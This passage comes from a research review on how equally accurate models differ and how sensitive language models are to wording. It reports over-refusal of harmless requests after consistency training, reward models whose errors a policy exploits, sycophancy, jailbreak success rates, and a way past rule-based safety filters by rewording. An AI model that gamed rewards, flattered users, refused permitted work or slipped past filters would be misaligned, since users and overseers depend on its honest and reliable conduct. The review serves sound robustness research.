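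| 8 models, both penalties | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| 8 models, both penalties, then fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained directly on each test's distribution | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

A model with ordinary training scored 99.8% when the digit matched the label but 50%, no better than guessing, on the house number and vehicle tests. With only the penalty for similarity, the models tended to rely on one or a few pixels, which Teney and colleagues compare to adversarial examples. With both penalties, eight models were enough to find all four pictures. To approximate the manifold, Teney and colleagues used unlabelled images from the training set and also from the test sets, which a developer may not have.

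They also tested the method on detecting tumours in microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They kept an existing network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. Changing the random seed made almost no difference. Training 12 classifiers to differ from one another widened the range of accuracy in both directions, and the best one reached 81.6% on images from new hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training.

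These figures apply only if the developer can identify the best model. Accuracy on the original hospitals did not predict accuracy on the new ones, so the developer cannot use the usual held-out data to choose. But testing the models on a labelled sample of 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, ranked them almost perfectly. A developer without such a sample can examine which parts of the image each model uses and ask an expert to choose.

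### Choosing a robust model or switching between several

For small decision trees, a program can list the near-optimal trees and measure each one's robustness, so a developer can choose the most robust. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, which found individual near-optimal trees that did as well on robustness, fairness or stability as trees trained directly for those properties. With a large neural network, the developer can only choose among the models that training produces.

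Hsu and colleagues propose keeping several near-optimal models and replacing one when someone discovers an attack on it. They call this reactive robustness. It works only if the replacement behaves differently on the attacked inputs. If $\hat f$ is the attacked model, $f$ the replacement and $S'$ the set of attacked inputs, then

$$\big|L_{S'}(f) - L_{S'}(\hat f)\big| \le H_{S'}(f, \hat f),$$

where $L_{S'}$ is the error rate on those inputs and $H_{S'}$ is the share of them on which the models disagree. If an attack makes the original model wrong every time and the replacement disagrees with it on 10% of the attacked inputs, the replacement can be right on at most 10% of them. Marx and colleagues' limit on disagreement does not cover attacked inputs, so a larger difference is possible.

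For linear classifiers, the effect depends on the angle between the models' weights. An attack of size $\eta$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, aimed at a model with weights $\hat w$, lowers the score of a model with weights $w$ by

$$\eta\,\|w\|\cos(w, \hat w).$$

At an angle of 60°, the replacement loses half as much as it would if the attack had targeted it directly, and at 90° it loses nothing. If its decision boundary is parallel to the original, it loses as much as it would in a direct attack.

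To test this, Hsu and colleagues used several sets of near-optimal trees. In each set, they found every change that would fool the best tree and applied those changes to the other trees. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's were usually more accurate on the altered data.

Switching models does not make any of them less sensitive, and an attacker who knows which one is in use can defeat it just as easily. If the set contains a robust model, choosing it is therefore better than rotating among fragile ones. Rotation also gives little protection if all the models use the same fragile features. An attacker may target several models at once, although Hsu and colleagues argue that this is demanding and may be impossible when the models are diverse enough. They report that switching remained feasible for decision trees under such attacks.

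Keeping a diverse set has a cost in privacy if outsiders can see the models. Each near-optimal model approximates how often the training data have a positive label for a given type of input, and the models' errors partly cancel when an attacker averages them. Let $p$ be the true share of positive labels, $\mu$ the average prediction of all $N$ models and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their predictions. If an attacker averages $m$ of the models at random, the expected distance from $p$ is at most

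$$\sqrt{(p-\mu)^2 + \frac{N-m}{(N-1)\,m}\,\sigma^2}.$$

With 1,000 models, a standard deviation of 0.3 and no overall bias, the limit falls from 0.3 for one model to 0.09 for ten and 0.03 for a hundred.

Hsu and colleagues also ran an attack to reconstruct the training records from released trees. They trained sets of near-optimal trees on 100 records and gave the attacker up to 200 trees. The attacker reconstructed the records more accurately when the trees were more diverse. On the reoffending data, the attacker's reconstruction error fell by about half a point for each percentage point of extra accuracy under attack. On a set of credit records, it fell by about one point, so the same protection meant losing roughly twice as much privacy. They suggest that organisations keep a diverse set for internal use and limit how many of the models they publish.

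## Does the argument carry over to large language models?

The argument carries over only in part. Language models trained in the same way can behave differently, and rewording a question can change a model's answer, but researchers have not yet shown that the first fact explains the second.

One difficulty is defining a small change to a text. An attacker can shift a pixel by 1% of its range, but can't change a letter by a fraction. Researchers therefore call a change to a text small if it keeps the meaning. Typos, paraphrases, extra spaces and reordered answer options usually do. Such a change may still be large for the model, which processes text in chunks called tokens, because a typo can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens.

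A question can also be changed in many small ways. If 20 of its words each have two acceptable synonyms, it has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions with the same meaning. Testing a few of them measures typical sensitivity, but the worst version may do much more damage.

Many requests to a language model have no single right answer. Two itineraries for the same trip can both be good, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Domain rules are also hard to write down. The rule "cat implies animal" can be written as a relation between a model's scores for two labels, but no formula corresponds to "be honest".

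### Underspecified prompts

A prompt can be underspecified even if training fully determines the model. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for prompts that omit essential requirements and so allow several valid but inconsistent behaviours. For example, the instructions for a travel assistant may not mention visa reminders, which the developer can fix by adding a sentence. Underspecified training is a different problem, because two separately trained copies of a model may respond differently even to a complete prompt.

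Training affects how a model fills the gaps in a prompt. Yang and colleagues collected 60 requirements for three tasks and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This figure was 70.7% for format requirements, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather.

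Performance on unstated requirements was also less stable after model updates. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. These versions differ in much more than a random seed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of underspecified training. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because performance on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as prompts included more of them.

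Giving a model the same incomplete task several times may not reveal that information is missing. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that for 50.3% to 73.0% of incomplete programming tasks in one collection, all ten programs a model wrote behaved the same way. The programs all followed one reading of the task, which may not be the one the user intended.

### Training the same model more than once

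The clearest evidence of underspecified training comes from reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained a language model called T5 with five random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

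The 25 models had nearly the same held-out accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. In some of these cases, the two answers may have been almost equally good.

Two equally accurate reward models can disagree much more often than two equally accurate, good image classifiers. The largest reward models were right on 71.4% of the comparisons between summaries, so each was wrong on about 29%. By Marx and colleagues' bound, two such models could disagree on up to 57% of ordinary comparisons.

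Differences between reward models become a weakness when a language model learns to maximise the score from just one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the language model's answers scored worse under other reward models, especially those with a different pretraining seed. The language model had partly exploited errors peculiar to its own reward model, much as an adversarial example can exploit one network's random weights. However, the experiment doesn't measure sensitivity to small changes, because the answers were not small edits of better ones.

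Combining several reward models made the language model exploit their errors less, and it helped more when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. The language model still exploited errors that all the reward models shared. For example, training for factual accuracy led to summaries that were too short.

A later experiment gives weaker evidence. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data gave substantially different scores to the same answers. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied, so the models' scores differed by more than a constant amount. This variation alone doesn't show how often the models would choose different answers.

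In language models, the effect of the seed may depend on model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of copies of a model trained with different seeds. The copies first became more alike and then diverged. Copies of larger models grew more alike again late in training, but those of smaller models never did. Even the larger copies might differ on a stress test, because agreement on the next token in ordinary text is equivalent only to agreement on held-out images.

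Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model repeatedly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs, but its models have 14 million to 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Repeating fine-tuning takes less compute than repeating pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the fine-tuning seed moved a benchmark score by about twice the 3.4-point sampling error expected from 1,000 questions. Ordinary testing could tell the fine-tuned copies apart by their benchmark scores, so this is not a clean case of underspecification.

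### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Older models could be extremely sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It altered the questions in four ways: word-level changes such as typos and split words, padding with characters such as quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. In human and automated checks, 99.8% of the altered questions examined kept all the crucial information.

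The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
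| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding did little harm to the two commercial models, but word-level changes lowered their scores about as much as those of the other models. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Written-out reasoning helped only slightly, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average drop in score from 2.79 to 2.38 points in a separate test of three word-level changes.

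An attacker could lower accuracy by more than these figures indicate. If typos make a model fail on 7% of the questions and split words make it fail on a different 7%, applying either change to every question lowers accuracy by 7 points. An attacker who picks the worse change for each question lowers it by 14.

Average accuracy also hides how often individual answers change. Romanou and colleagues therefore divide the variance in correctness into two parts:

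$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}},$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $V_{\text{item}}$ measures differences between questions and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ measures differences between versions of the same question. Suppose one model always answers the same half of the questions correctly, however they are worded, while another answers every question correctly in half of its versions. Both are 50% accurate and have a total variance of 0.25. For the first model, all of it is $V_{\text{item}}$, and for the second, all of it is $V_{\text{prompt}}$.

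$V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers may have changed by chance.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also distinguishes accuracy from stability, in models that judge from images how well a robot carried out an instruction. Some models were accurate on average but changed their judgment when the instruction was reworded, while others were stable but consistently wrong.

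Some behaviours do not depend on wording. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), models had to choose, for example, whether to attend first to an unframed watercolour or to a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Across 262 pairs of original and paraphrased prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in what they put first. Individual answers may still have changed in both directions and cancelled out on average.

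### The missing link

None of these studies shows that underspecified training causes sensitivity to wording. The experiments with repeated training did not measure how each copy responds to changes that preserve meaning, and Romanou and colleagues tested only one copy of each model. The nearest evidence is in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). Small models from separate pretraining runs on the same data failed on noticeably different attacks, while copies from one run failed on nearly the same ones. This is the pattern to expect from underspecified training, but the attacks were not small changes to prompts that the models had handled correctly.

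Sensitivity to small input changes may have causes other than underspecification. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on mathematical answers. In the original benchmark, every correct answer appeared in a box and every wrong one followed a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model seems to have relied partly on the format, much as the skin classifier relied on surgical ink. If format predicts quality in the training data, the problem may be a structural conflict rather than underspecification.

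### Training for consistency

For a large language model, the closest equivalent to a response rule such as monotonicity is that an irrelevant cue must not change the answer. Consistency training teaches this rule using the model's own answers. For example, the model first answers "What is 2 + 2?" The developer then adds a user's opinion, "I like the answer 5", to the question and trains the model to give the same answer as before.

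*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two versions of consistency training. One trains the model's output to match its output for the plain prompt, and the other does the same with its internal activations. The researchers applied both to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and to jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with text meant to prevent a refusal.

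With either version, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, resisted a user's wrong suggestion about 80% of the time, up from 67.8%, and lost no accuracy on ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted 86.0% of the time, and training on outputs raised this only to 89.2%.

The effect on jailbreaks was larger but came with a drawback. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

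| Training | Attacks that succeeded, ClearHarm | Attacks that succeeded, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Same outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Same activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

Training on outputs blocked most of the attacks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The two collections of harmless requests are small, with 86 and 105 requests. These were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer needless refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help.

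The attacks included types that the model had not seen in training, but nobody designed them against the trained model, so the results don't show how well it would withstand an adaptive attack. Consistency training is a soft constraint, and it applies only to the cues that the developer thought to include.

The rule also doesn't determine how a model satisfies it internally. On Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs and training on activations produced almost the same resistance to sycophancy and the same accuracy. But training on outputs pushed the activations for plain and altered prompts further apart, while training on activations barely improved the match between outputs.

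A model can satisfy the rule by giving the same wrong answer to every version of a request. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the harmful requests that the model refused in their plain form, because it could otherwise have learned to comply consistently.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained 108 models to misbehave and then applied seven consistency methods to them. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs.

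One reason sycophancy can rise is that some methods generate several answers and train the model on the one in which it has the most confidence. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and it is always more confident in those. A method that selects from three answers then picks a sycophantic one unless all three are honest, so the probability is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If the model is always less confident in its sycophantic answers, the method picks one only when all three are sycophantic, and the probability is 0.4³, or 6%. Africa and Mani's experiments suggest that selection contributes to the rise in sycophancy, while much of the fall in other faults comes simply from training on the model's own outputs.

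The seven methods included both methods that reduced sycophancy for Irpan and colleagues. The starting models may explain the conflict, since Africa and Mani had trained theirs on examples in which the user was always right and the model always agreed.

Wu and colleagues applied a similar rule to reward models, adding a penalty for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table shows how often the models preferred the better answer before and after changes that should not affect the choice.

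| Type of task | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy on every type of task, and it helped with changes other than paraphrases. On safety, however, the drop was smaller only because the model with the penalty started from a lower accuracy. Even on the altered answers, it was less accurate than the model without the penalty.

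Wu and colleagues did not design any of these changes for a particular model, and they expect that targeted ones would do more damage.

### Safety filters and fixed formats

Some safety filters use explicit rules about labels. *R²-Guard* (2024) scores a text for several kinds of harm and combines the scores using weighted logical rules. One rule is that self-harm content is unsafe, and another is that instructions for self-harm count as self-harm content. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model translates a written policy into logical statements and rules. A language model then estimates how likely each statement is to be true of a text, and a separate logic program works out whether the text breaks the policy.

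The rules specify only how the judgements combine. If an attacker lowers the score for "self-harm" but leaves "instructions for self-harm" high, the filter can still flag the text because of the second rule. But if one rewording lowers both scores, the text satisfies the rules and passes, just as an attacker could get past the animal rules by changing related labels together.

A rule can also fix part of a model's internal structure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that must express its output through a library of concepts chosen before training. This requirement narrows the near-optimal set and gives every copy the same vocabulary for explaining its answers. But copies can still have different weights, and a shared vocabulary does not limit how strongly a typo affects each concept.

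Developers can enforce an output format more strictly by using a program that removes every token that would break the format at each step of generation. The model then chooses among the remaining tokens. If the program is correct, this hard constraint prevents any attack from making the model produce an invalid format, but the model still chooses the content. For example, if a loan assistant may output only "approve" or "reject", rewording an application can still change which one it chooses.
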